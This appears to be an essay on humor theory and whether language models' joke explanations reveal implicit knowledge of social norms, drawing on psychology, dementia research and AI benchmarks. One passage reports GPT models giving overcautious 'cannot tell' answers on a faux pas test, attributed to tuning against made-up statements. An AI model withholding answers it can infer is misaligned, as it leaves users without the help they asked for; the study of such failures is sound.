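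The standard reply is that a person must experience both interpretations at once. According to Warren and McGraw's encyclopedia entry, someone may grasp both logically without experiencing them together. When someone explains a joke to a friend who didn't get it, the friend sees what is wrong and why it is all right, but still doesn't laugh. Perhaps the pedestrian, too, never feels the breach and its harmlessness at the same moment.

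That is plausible, but it makes the theory too hard to refute unless researchers can measure simultaneity without relying on whether people laugh. The 2010 experiment checked only whether people could interpret the behavior both ways, and more than half of those who could showed no amusement. Earleywine and Mankoff suggest a more modest reading, that benign violations are funnier on average than comparable things that are not benign violations. The evidence supports this claim, but it is weaker than Veatch's, which a single counterexample could refute.

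### Is a pun a violation?

The theory's supporters count many things as violations, and the lab's list includes insults, flatulence, unusual accents, puns, absurdities and non sequiturs. Critics suspect that anything funny can be called a violation after the fact. As Hatzithomas reports, Hurley, Dennett and Adams point out that people break rules of grammar and spelling all the time, so ordinary conversation would be constantly amusing if such breaches were funny in themselves.

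The reply is that most slips are not benign in the right way, because they break one norm without satisfying another. In SPSP's example, "jokes about German sausages are the wurst", the last word is a misspelling of "worst" but the correct spelling of the German word for sausage. An ordinary typo is not correct on any reading. This answers the objection, but incongruity theorists already describe a word that fits on only one of two readings as an incongruity and its resolution, so calling it a violation seems to add little.

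In McGraw and Warren's 2010 experiments, a credit union raffling off a Hummer was meant to be an unfunny control, but it amused 56% of the students who read about it, compared with 72% for a church holding the same raffle, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a note, McGraw and Warren suggest that the control accidentally contained a benign violation, because "Hummer" is also slang for a sexual act. They may be right, but if researchers can find a violation wherever people laugh unexpectedly, laughter at a control can never count against the theory.

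Recent results from Indonesia raise a similar worry. In Umam, Okti Rusliyanti and Reski Oktaviani's *Norms Violation and Dark Personality* (2025), 40 participants watched videos, and the greater the violation they saw, the more amused they were. In a second study, 160 participants found casual jokes both funnier than dark ones and less of a violation. Both results fit a theory that jokes can contain too little or too much violation, but the theory didn't predict the best amount in advance.

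The theory can be proved wrong. It makes opposite predictions about the car and the toe, and either could have turned out false, as could its prediction about the kitten. Researchers can test the theory when they say beforehand which rule a behavior breaks and what makes the breach safe, which is easiest to do for moral and social rules.

Those are also the rules that matter when using jokes to study social norms, so the broad sense of "violation" can be misleading. If a pun violates a linguistic norm, then perhaps every joke contains a violation, but that doesn't mean every joke involves a social norm. The atom joke and the one about the photon traveling light don't involve any.

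### What getting the joke requires

When a joke does depend on a social rule, the theory implies that a full explanation needs more than the rule. To explain why a third of readers laughed at the mother who pockets the tips, one has to know that the tips belong to the staff and roughly how serious the theft is. It is worse than taking home a centerpiece but much less bad than robbing the bartender at knifepoint, which would probably have amused fewer people. One also has to know that the theft is harmless to the reader, though the staff lose their money.

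The experiments suggest how to test each kind of knowledge separately, by changing one detail of a story and asking how people's reactions would change. The two kitten stories break the same rule, and equal numbers of people called the behavior wrong, but the purring version amused more than twice as many. Neither a person nor a model could predict that difference from the rule alone. The church raffle could test knowledge of the audience. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers both disapproved, but the shares who were amused differed by thirty percentage points, so a prediction of disapproval would be correct for both groups and still miss that difference.

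Such a test needs an answer key, which depends on whose reactions it records. People differ in commitment and distance, so they also differ in what seems harmless to them. Fan and colleagues note that the limits of "benign" are hard to determine, and they describe research on "cavalier humor beliefs", the attitude that a joke is only a joke. People who hold this attitude more strongly enjoy morally offensive jokes more. McGraw thinks comedies do badly abroad because cultures differ in what makes a violation benign, while physical comedy does better because anyone can see what has gone wrong.

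Kant and Norman object that the theory largely leaves out who is telling the joke and who is listening. They propose adding the social distance between teller, listener and subject, and any difference in power between them. In one example, a grandfather makes a joke with a word that younger people consider an insult. His grandchild may laugh anyway, assuming he means well and doesn't know how the word sounds now. The same word from a manager might lead to a complaint. If a model is asked whether the joke is harmless but isn't told who is involved, there is no single right answer. Most of the percentages that could serve as an answer key come from American students, so a model that predicted them well would mostly be predicting what American students find harmless.

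The theory is also hard to apply to machines. For Veatch, a violation depends on the perceiver's own emotional commitment, and a perceiver with no commitment doesn't get the joke. Taken literally, this would mean that a program without feelings could never get a joke. But Veatch's scale does not distinguish holding a commitment from knowing that other people hold it. An anthropologist can explain a joke about a food taboo that means nothing to her, because she knows what the taboo means to the people who laugh. Joke comprehension seems to require only this knowledge of other people's commitments, though amusement may require a commitment of one's own.

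The scale is more useful for interpreting a tuned model that calls a joke offensive. Veatch's offended listener sees the violation but no longer sees what makes it benign. The model's objection may likewise reflect information about the norm, but it is not evidence that the model knows why other people would find the breach harmless enough to laugh at. An evaluator could ask about that in a follow-up question.

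## From getting a joke to knowing a norm: the argument and its premises

In a joke from Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012), an article about a theory of humor, the devil offers a lawyer a brilliant career, a seat on the Supreme Court and a film about his life in return for the souls of his wife and three children. The lawyer thinks hard, then asks, "There's a catch, right?" Neither character mentions that a man should not trade his family for a job, but a listener who didn't know this wouldn't know what the lawyer has overlooked.

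If a language model explains the joke correctly, one can argue that it has used a norm:

1. Some jokes are funny only because someone breaches a social norm in a way that seems harmless.
2. To get such a joke, one must register the norm, the breach and whatever makes the breach harmless.
3. The model's answers show that it gets the joke.
4. Therefore the model uses information about a norm that nobody asked it for.

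The conclusion follows if the premises are true and the joke is the kind premise 1 describes. Premise 1 is a weaker claim than benign violation theory, according to which all humor involves a breach that seems harmless.

### What the conclusion claims

An implicit norm model is information about norms that a language model uses when it hasn't been asked about norms. ("Model" here means something like a map, not a program.) The information need not be a set of rules, but it has to affect the answer. For example, if the joke were changed so that the devil wanted the lawyer's parking space instead of his family, a language model that uses the norm should no longer explain the joke by the lawyer's callousness.

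Having an implicit norm model is different from stating a norm when asked, endorsing it, or obeying it. A con man who explains the joke perfectly is using the norm, although he may not accept or follow it. Brain damage can also leave people knowing norms but failing to follow them. Greene and Haidt (2002) report that patients with frontal lobe damage keep their abstract social knowledge despite disastrous real-life judgment. Saver and Damasio (1991) had described one such patient in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge*.

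Stating a norm and using it may also draw on partly different abilities. *Resting-state EEG connectome topology and social norm processing in healthy young adults* makes this point about two tests for people, one asking directly whether behaviors are acceptable and the other asking them to interpret social scenes. A language model could likewise explain jokes about norms well but do badly on a questionnaire about the same norms, or the reverse.

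### Jokes and hidden assumptions

In their book *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams make a general case that humor exposes how a mind works. They argue that the brain constantly guesses what is going on from limited information, and that amusement is its reward for catching the wrong guesses. Greengross and Mankoff (2012) list the conditions for humor in *Inside "Inside Jokes"*, their review of the book. A belief enters a person's picture of the situation unnoticed, and the person takes it to be true. The person then discovers that it is false, and the discovery causes no strong bad feeling.

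Listeners to the joke about the lawyer believe, without noticing it, that he is sweating over his family. The last line reveals that he was looking for the small print. Listeners supply that belief themselves, and they probably wouldn't do so without some idea of what a father ought to agonize over. If Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right, jokes can reveal assumptions that people don't know they are making and that a questionnaire might miss.

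Greengross and Mankoff doubt that a corrected mistake is either necessary or sufficient for humor. People laugh at *Seinfeld* episodes they have seen many times, when they have no false belief left to correct. When people hear that a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most answer that the ball costs ten cents. They don't laugh when they learn that it costs five. These examples count against the theory as an account of what makes things funny, but they count less strongly against the claim that many jokes work by exploiting a hidden assumption.

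The idea is harder to apply to language models because the theory concerns minds that jump to conclusions under time pressure, and a model might explain the lawyer's question without first making the wrong assumption. A researcher could check whether the model makes that assumption by stopping the joke just before the last line and asking what the lawyer is worried about. If it answers that he is worried about his family, it has supplied the norm without help from the punchline.

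### Jokes that need no social norm

The objection to premise 1 is that wordplay, like the joke about the photon traveling light, doesn't depend on a social norm. *Belief and the Basis of Humor* gives another example: "What comes after advanced calculus? False teeth." Even if wordplay breaks a linguistic norm, as *AI Humor Generation* (2025) suggests, knowing that "calculus" is also a dentist's word for tartar is no evidence of knowing how to treat one's family.

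Premise 1 still holds, because it only says that some jokes depend on a breach. But the objection limits which test scores count as evidence. Suppose a test has 60 puns and 40 norm jokes, and a model gets every pun but only ten of the norm jokes. It scores 70% overall but misses three-quarters of the jokes that test its grasp of norms.

People, too, can find one kind of joke harder than the other. *Assessing Theory of Mind by Humor* describes an earlier study in which autistic adults enjoyed pun cartoons about as much as other people did, but had difficulty with cartoons that required working out what a character was thinking. Working out someone's thoughts is a different ability from knowing a norm, though many norm jokes require both.

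### Getting a norm joke without knowing the norm

Premise 2 is more vulnerable. In stock jokes, lawyers are greedy and bargains with the devil have a catch. A model that had learned only these two conventions could answer that the lawyer is too greedy to see the catch, and most graders would accept that. The model would not have used any information about what people owe their families.

Research on dementia suggests that people sometimes rely on stock forms too. Clark, Nicholas and colleagues (2015), in *Humour processing in frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, tested 22 patients with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a disease that damages the front of the brain and changes how people behave toward others. The patients judged whether each of 60 cartoons without captions was meant as a joke. Some were stock jokes, such as a man slipping on a banana peel, and others were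 new jokes, such as a snail declaring its love to a tape dispenser. The rest showed ordinary scenes or bizarre ones with no point.

For stock scenes, the odds that the patients would call a cartoon a joke were 7.3 times higher if it really was one. For new scenes they were 3.5 times higher, partly because the patients tended to call the pointless bizarre cartoons jokes. Healthy people did better on both and showed no gap between them. The evidence for the patients' gap is weak, since the difference barely reached statistical significance and was not significantly different from the healthy group's result. Still, it is a good reason to test language models on jokes with an unfamiliar form as well as unfamiliar wording.

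A listener may also learn the norm from the joke. In *What Makes a Joke Bad*, Cundall and Macagno follow Aristotle in treating jokes as arguments with an unstated premise. Ronald Reagan once said he had left orders to wake him in any national emergency, even if he was in a Cabinet meeting. The unstated premise is that he sleeps in Cabinet meetings. Someone who has never heard this can work it out from the words "even if" and accept it for the sake of the joke, a step philosophers of language call accommodation.

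Listeners can pick up norms in the same way. Suppose a woman says that her cousin thanked the baker twice last week, and now the whole family is too ashamed to leave the house. No real village has this rule, as far as anyone knows, but the listener gathers that thanking the baker twice is scandalous there. Getting the joke still requires registering the norm, so premise 2 holds. But getting the joke doesn't show that the listener knew the norm beforehand. To show prior knowledge, a test needs jokes whose wording doesn't reveal the norm.

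### Explanations from memory

The objection to premise 3 is that a model may repeat an explanation from its training data. Researchers can check for this by altering the joke, as they have done with puns, and seeing whether the explanation changes to match. The same problem arises with psychologists' tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people know and believe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work from 2023 in which large models such as GPT-4 passed a well-known test of what one character believes another believes, but sometimes failed reworded versions.

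A lower score on altered items does not always mean that a model memorized the originals, because the changes may make the items harder for everyone. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT models and 757 people on altered stories about false beliefs. The models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but the people also failed on half of the alterations. Tests that use altered jokes therefore need human scores for comparison.

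### When a model misses the joke

A model that misses a norm joke may still know the norm. Under Premise 2, a model must register the norm to get the joke, but other things are necessary too, and a failure could come from any of them.

In a joke used in a study of stroke patients, a neighbor who is always borrowing things asks Smith whether he is using his lawnmower this afternoon. Smith warily says that he is. The neighbor replies that in that case Smith won't need his golf clubs, so he'll borrow those. To get the joke, the listener needs to know some norms about borrowing, but also has to see that Smith's excuse for keeping the mower has removed his excuse for keeping the clubs.

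Brownell, Michel and colleagues (1982), in *Surprise And Coherence*, had patients with damage to the right side of the brain choose the right punchline for such jokes from four endings. They chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with 81% for healthy people. Half of their errors were non sequiturs, such as a remark that the grass is greener on the other side, compared with 18% of the healthy group's errors. The patients seemed to know that a joke should end in a surprise, but had trouble connecting the surprise to the story. Nothing in the results suggests that they had forgotten how neighbors should behave. (The study had no group with damage elsewhere in the brain, so the problem may not be specific to the right side.)

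### A test with four wedding presents

A better test would vary the breach and the harm separately while keeping surprise constant. Suppose every story begins, "On the morning of his sister's wedding, Leo still has no present." The four endings differ in whether Leo breaks the rule against giving away what isn't his to give, and in whether anyone is harmed. After each story, a researcher asks the model whether it was meant as a joke, without mentioning rules or right and wrong. The table gives invented figures for how often three kinds of model would answer yes.

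| Ending | Breach | Harm | Tracks only surprise | Tracks only breaches | Tracks both breach and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wraps up the toaster from her kitchen, and she says she has one just like it. | Yes | No | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| He wraps up the inhaler from her handbag, and that night she needs it. | Yes | Yes | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| He buys her a toaster, and it has eleven slots. | No | No | 50% | 10% | 10% |
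| He buys her a toaster, and it burns down her kitchen. | No | Yes | 50% | 10% | 10% |

The key figure is how much more a harmless ending matters when Leo breaks the rule than when he doesn't. For the model that tracks both breach and harmlessness, a harmless ending adds 80 points when he breaks the rule (90 − 10) and none when he doesn't (10 − 10), a difference of 80. For the other two models, the difference is zero.

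It would also be zero for a model that gave every story 10 points, plus 40 for a breach and 40 for harmlessness. That model would answer yes to the four endings 90%, 50%, 50% and 10% of the time. It would still rank the toaster from the sister's kitchen highest, so a researcher who looked only at the top choice would miss that the model scored harmlessness separately from the breach.

To keep surprise constant, the researcher would compute each ending's average surprisal from the model's own word probabilities and adjust the wording until the four averages roughly matched. The surprisal of the most surprising single word should match too, since one word such as "inhaler" can account for most of an ending's total. If a company doesn't release its model's probabilities, the researcher has to use another model's, which is less reliable. *Frame-shifting* describes a precedent from brain research,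 an experiment designed to distinguish the brain's response to reinterpreting a joke from its response to mere surprise.

Endings with equal surprisal can still differ in how well they work as jokes. The sister's remark makes sense of the story and the eleven slots do not, so a model could pick out the remark by its resolution alone. A fifth ending could test for this. In it, Leo buys a toaster because his mother told him to prepare a toast, which gives the story a resolution but no breach. If a model answers yes to both the toaster and the sister's remark, it may be detecting resolutions. The important comparison is then between the toaster and the inhaler, provided that people find those two endings equally coherent. People should answer all the questions in any case, because some of them will find the eleven slots funny.

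*Harm or Humor* (2026), a related benchmark, labels jokes in text, images and video by whether their harm is explicit or implicit. It is meant to keep models from succeeding on surface cues alone. Its labels concern harm, whereas the wedding stories also vary whether anyone breaks a rule.

### Humor and norm knowledge in dementia

If getting norm jokes requires information about norms, people who lose that information should have trouble with the jokes. Frontotemporal dementia offers a partial test. In *Altered Sense of Humor in Dementia*, Clark, Nicholas and colleagues (2015) collected questionnaires about 48 people with dementia from people who had known them for at least fifteen years. All 15 patients with the behavioral variant (bvFTD) had a changed sense of humor, as did all seven with semantic dementia, which erodes knowledge of words and concepts.

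About half of the patients in these two groups showed humor that the researchers classed as frankly inappropriate, such as laughing at news of natural disasters, a wife injuring herself, a badly parked car or a barking dog. Judging by these examples, they laughed whether or not anyone had broken a norm or been harmed. None of the 26 patients with other dementias showed humor of this kind, though some of them occasionally laughed at things that others did not find funny.

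Clark and colleagues argue that satire requires an understanding of social norms. As that would predict, the patients liked satire less than healthy people did but liked slapstick about as much. But among the patients with bvFTD, no measure of humor correlated with scores on a test of recognizing emotions and sarcasm. With only 15 patients, the study could easily have missed a real correlation. Humor may also depend partly on abilities that such tests don't measure.

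Researchers have also asked patients about norms directly. De Boer, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Impairments in knowledge of social norms*, gave 34 patients with bvFTD a questionnaire of 22 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is acceptable to spit on the floor (no) or to ask a coworker's age (yes). The patients averaged 15.0 correct answers and healthy people 19.0. The patients' extra errors came mostly from condemning acceptable behavior, such as wearing the same shirt twice in two weeks. They did not approve of significantly more bad behavior than healthy people did.

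It is doubtful that this result shows the patients still know what is forbidden and laugh oddly for some other reason, because someone who answered "no" to all 22 questions would get 12 right and never approve of anything bad. De Boer and colleagues found that a strong bias toward answering "no" was more common among the patients. An earlier validation of the questionnaire, *Impaired Knowledge of Social Norms in Dementia and Psychiatric Disorders*, found that approval of bad behavior did distinguish bvFTD from Alzheimer's disease.

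Humor and norm knowledge often decline in the same disease. This fits premise 2 but falls well short of proving it, because none of these studies gave the same patients both jokes and direct questions about the same norms. The two declines could have separate causes.

### The faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues gave language models a test that comes closer to the joke argument because it depends on unstated norms. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her best friend Lisa visits, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The questions include whether anyone said something they shouldn't have (yes) and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new (no). Readers have to know already that insulting a friend's new curtains is hurtful, because the story doesn't state it.

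The researchers tested three tuned models in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. The score depended on the question about what the speaker knew. GPT-4 did worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got almost nothing right. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three across all the tests, did better than people, scoring perfectly in 14 of its 15 sessions.

The GPT models' low scores did not come from ignorance of the norm. Both recognized that someone like Jill would feel hurt, and sometimes explained why. Nearly all their errors were replies that the story didn't give enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. Only two of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. (Taken literally, the cautious answer is defensible, since the story never says what Lisa knew.)

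Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew, they might find several possibilities but be unable to rank them, or they might identify the most likely answer but not commit to it. The researchers then asked the models whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. GPT-4 answered every item correctly and GPT-3.5 improved greatly, which supports the third explanation. Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's measures to reduce made-up statements had made the models overcautious. This is plausible, but the researchers tested only tuned models, so they could not compare GPT-4 with its base model.

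A model that always answered "didn't know" would also have got every item right. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each in three versions: one where the speaker seemed not to know, one where they seemed to know, and a neutral one. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction, as 900 people's did. It said it couldn't tell in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral version, compared with 6 and 17 for the versions that gave a hint.

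LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral stories from those in which the speaker seemed to know. It also reported an improper remark in every version of every story, while people reported one in only 19% of responses to the neutral stories, and GPT-4 in 15%. LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score on the original test may therefore have come from a tendency to answer that a remark was improper and that the speaker didn't know, answers that earned points on that test.

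Later reviews mostly question whether language models have theory of mind. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most authors are skeptical, and cites models failing after trivial changes to the stories. Some of that evidence concerns GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and is a poor guide to what current models can do.

The same two checks would work for jokes. If a model answers that the catch the lawyer missed is unclear, a researcher can ask which catch is most likely before deciding that the model doesn't know the norm. If a model explains every norm joke correctly, the researcher can test whether it also reports a breach in similar stories where nobody does anything wrong.

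## What models know about norms when asked directly

Researchers can test whether a language model has learned a norm through direct elicitation, which means asking it how appropriate people would find a behavior, such as a man trading away his children. This is quicker than writing jokes, and researchers can check the answers against surveys. It is also the baseline for any joke test. If a model already answers direct questions about a norm correctly, asking it to explain a joke about that norm is useful only if researchers can learn something from the explanation that they can't learn from the direct answers.

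### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 555 scenarios, which crossed 37 behaviors, such as belching, flirting and reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. Each of the 555 American participants rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that has since been retired, to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. They asked five times and averaged the answers.

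To compare the model with people, they used the mean absolute error, the average distance between someone's ratings and the group's averages. For a person who gave ratings r₁ to rₙ to scenarios with group averages m₁ to mₙ, it is

MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |rᵢ − mᵢ|.

For example, the group averages were 7.72 for waving to a friend in one's own room, 6.43 for reading in church and 4.57 for kissing at the movies. Someone who rated these 9, 5 and 4 would be off by 1.28, 1.43 and 0.57, for a mean absolute error of 1.09.

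GPT-4.5's error was 0.68, lower than any participant's. Part of this advantage came from its use of decimals, because participants could answer only in whole numbers. When its estimates were rounded, GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants. Three models released later in 2025 did nearly as well.

| Model | Error | Error with rounded estimates | Participants beaten with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
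| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02, almost five points too low. Waving to someone in a bedroom is slightly odd, but hardly anyone would disapprove, so the model may have treated unusual behavior as inappropriate. The three later models were all within 1.2 points on this scenario.

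The error on reading in church was harder to fix. GPT-4.5 rated the behavior 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models took "reading" to mean a private activity during the service, while participants thought of hymns and scripture. GPT-5 erred in the other direction, by 1.62 points. All four models also rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. Across the 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60. A researcher who uses one model to check another's judgments about norms should therefore expect them to share some mistakes.

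Strimling and colleagues qualify the claim that the models beat nearly everyone, because the models predicted an average while the participants gave their own views. If a dog lover rates bringing a dog to church at 8 and the average is 2, her rating counts as an error of six points, even if she knows that most people would object.

Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is more a report of what the rater thinks the shared standard is than a personal preference. *Whose Norms?* (2026) offers some support for this. Models allowed for personal preference in 32.6% of their answers to questions about what one would do personally, and in 15.3% of their answers to questions about what is socially appropriate. The gap was much smaller for people. Still, a case like the dog lover's is possible, and the models never had to set aside a view of their own.

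A fairer test would have people predict the average too, as Strimling and colleagues suggest, though they wouldn't necessarily do better. The landlords who underestimated each other's willingness to rent to unmarried couples would have been more accurate if they had reported their own views.

GPT-4.5's estimates still accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios. So a model's explanation of a joke about a man who belches at a job interview is poor evidence of anything new, because asking the model directly would probably have revealed the same norm.

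### Ninety societies

Whether a behavior breaches a norm also depends on where it happens. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, which combined 15 behaviors with 10 situations. A follow-up, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

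A model can misjudge how large a cultural difference is or which society is stricter. Suppose people rate kissing in a public park at 1.0 in one society and −1.0 in another. A model that estimates 0.4 and −0.4 correctly identifies the stricter society but underestimates the difference by more than half. A model that estimates −1.0 and 1.0 gets the size of the difference right but reverses the societies.

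The four models did badly on both counts. The standard deviation of their estimates across societies was on average only 43% to 49% of the survey's. To measure how well each model matched the pattern of differences, the researchers correlated its estimates with the survey averages across societies for each scenario. The average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correcting for sampling noise raised this only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

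The models did far better within a single society, where their estimates of which scenarios people find more or less acceptable correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. They seem to have a good general picture of everyday norms but to adjust it too little, and often in the wrong direction, from one society to another. In the average society, GPT-5.4 came closer to the survey averages than 46% of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. Both figures are well below the American results, although the comparison again had models predicting an average while people gave their own views.

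Eriksson and colleagues can't tell why the models underestimated the differences between societies. The models may have learned little about particular societies, the prompts may fail to bring out what they learned, or the models may translate it badly into numbers. A general tendency to avoid extreme numbers doesn't explain it, because within each society the models spread their ratings more widely than people did. Prompting in the local language raised the correlations slightly in 16 societies, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the models still made societies look too similar. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful test because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the difference between the two, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

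The models did best on behaviors that people associate with vulgarity. Some survey participants chose what a person who disapproved of a behavior would see as its main problem, from options including "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "lacks sense". GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior, giving models more text to learn from. They call this explanation provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviors. If it is right, a model may be better at judging where a bawdy joke would shock people than where a joke about someone talking at the wrong moment would make sense.

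When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. A joke test that doesn't say where a joke takes place may therefore measure how well a model applies its own idea of American norms. That idea isn't quite accurate, since the survey ratings of several other societies were closer to the models' ratings than the American survey ratings were.

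The survey is an imperfect answer key because about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students and the samples were not nationally representative. But the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

### What people do about a breach

Knowing that people disapprove of a behavior is different from knowing what they will do about it. Metanorms are the norms that govern how people react to a breach. For example, most people would think it rude to jump a queue, but they might also think it rude for a stranger to shout at the queue-jumper.

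Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested how models expect people to react to broken norms. They took 450 short descriptions of breaches from a collection based on Reddit posts, such as a man wearing his friend's and brother's underwear. They asked 871 American raters how the person who broke the norm would feel, how observers would feel, and what observers would do and should do. The observers were family and close friends, more distant acquaintances such as coworkers, or strangers. The eight possible responses were doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the person verbally, confronting them physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating. Six tuned models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions.

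The human raters expected reactions to depend heavily on closeness. For family and close friends, confrontation made up 35% of the expected responses and doing nothing 22%. For strangers, the figures were 8% and 60%. Rai and colleagues read this as a rule that entitles a brother, but not a passerby, to object to the borrowed underwear.

The models expected harsher enforcement than people did, predicting too much gossip and verbal confrontation for all three groups of observers, though the most capable models shifted toward predicting that strangers would do nothing. The models with downloadable weights overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The models also underestimated shame and guilt in family and close friends, who may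 be embarrassed on the person's behalf or feel partly responsible. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions that raters expected in this group, but about 4% to 11% in the models' answers.

Rai and colleagues suspect three causes. Text written by people may contain more moral outrage than everyday tolerance, tuning may reward decisive answers, and safety policies may push models to condemn bad behavior openly. Since the researchers tested no base models, they can't say how much comes from tuning. They also compared the models with how people expect others to react, rather than with how people actually react. People tend to overestimate how harshly others will react, so the models may be exaggerating expectations that are already too harsh.

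This bias could affect joke comprehension. If a model predicts a confrontation after every breach, it may not understand why people would laugh one off. But the study can't show whether that happens, because it offered neither amusement among its eight emotions nor laughing among its eight responses.

### Using a norm without being asked

Asking a model directly about a norm can't show whether it uses its knowledge of that norm when the question is about something else. A model must do this to have an implicit norm model.

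Research on planning suggests that the gap can be large. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 550 simulated first-person scenes, each with an ordinary goal, such as crossing a road. The model could reach the goal by following an unstated norm (using the crosswalk) or breaking it (walking straight across). With no hint about norms, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A broad hint, such as a mention of traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. Without a hint, no model ever washed the dishes it had used, but when told the rule, the models did so in 42.7% of trials.

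Part of the models' difficulty lay in the pictures, so the results don't show that models know norms but ignore them unless someone brings them up. Compliance by one model, Gemini 3 Pro, rose from 21.6% to 67.1% when Zhao and colleagues gave it a written description of the relevant objects and their positions, without stating any norm. Giving it general norms from a large database instead raised compliance only to 24.5%. The model apparently lacked the facts that made a norm relevant more than it lacked the norm, although the description may also have worked as a hint, since someone had chosen what to mention. A written joke is closer to the version with the description, because the teller has already picked out the facts that matter. Compliance is also a stricter test than a joke, because a model that leaves the dishes dirty may have registered the norm and not acted on it.

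In another test of unstated norms, *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats where the other members followed an unstated rule. In one example, students respond to bad exam results with dark one-liners, and sympathy is out of place. When the model broke the rule, the other members, played by another model, showed their disapproval. The model then apologized, changed its tone or otherwise backed down after 80.4% of direct rebukes but only 61.4% of mocking imitations.

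Mockery of this kind uses a joke to enforce a norm. To respond to it, a model has to work out that the remark isn't sincere and that its own behavior is the target. Jacniacki and Bilski take the lower figure as a sign that models more often fail to register irony as disapproval. That is plausible, but a model could also understand the joke and not change its behavior. Asking the model afterwards what the mocking message meant would help distinguish these explanations.

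### Harmless and harmful breaches

Appropriateness ratings also leave out what makes a breach benign. Fighting in church and farting in church might both get very low ratings, but only fighting is likely to seriously injure someone. The scenarios specify a behavior and a place, but not who gets hurt or who minds.

Some evidence suggests that models separate breaches of convention from more serious wrongs. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' ratings of moral wrongness with people's. On average, the models rated violations of care and fairness as more wrong than people did. But except for the models made by Meta and xAI, they rated the wrongness of breaching mere social norms at about zero on average. The two kinds of violation involve different acts, however, so a model could sort them by type without considering whether anyone came to harm.

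A stricter test would keep the breach the same and change only the harm, as in the stories about Leo's wedding presents. A researcher could ask a model directly how appropriate it is for Leo to wrap his sister's toaster or her inhaler, who would be hurt in each case, and what share of readers would laugh. The researcher would need the last question because a model could perfectly predict readers' disapproval of both kitten stories and still fail to predict which one amused more of them.

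## Explaining a joke: understanding or pattern matching

Much of the evidence on how well models explain jokes comes from cartoons in *The New Yorker*. Researchers didn't select these cartoons for jokes about social rules, so a good score may be strong evidence that a model understands humor but not that it understands social norms.

### The New Yorker caption contest

In the magazine's weekly contest, editors choose three finalists from the captions that readers submit, and readers vote for the winner. Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, turned 14 years of these contests into three tasks:

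- Matching: the model gets a cartoon and five captions, only one of which belongs to it. The other four were finalists in other contests. For a cartoon with absurdly large mugs, the right choice is "Can you please pass the cow?" and one of the wrong ones is "They only allow one carry-on."
- Ranking: the model picks the better of two captions for the same cartoon, which is largely a matter of taste.
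- Explanation: the model writes why a caption is funny. Human judges then choose between its explanation and one by a member of the research team, who wrote as if to a friend who didn't get the joke.

Some models worked from the images. Others were given written descriptions of the scene and of what was odd about it, so that misreading the picture wouldn't lower their scores. Random guessing on the matching task scores 20%. A model given only the five captions scored 19.4%, so the wording of the captions didn't reveal the answer. The best model working from images scored 62.3%, GPT-4 working from descriptions scored 84.5%, and people scored 94%.

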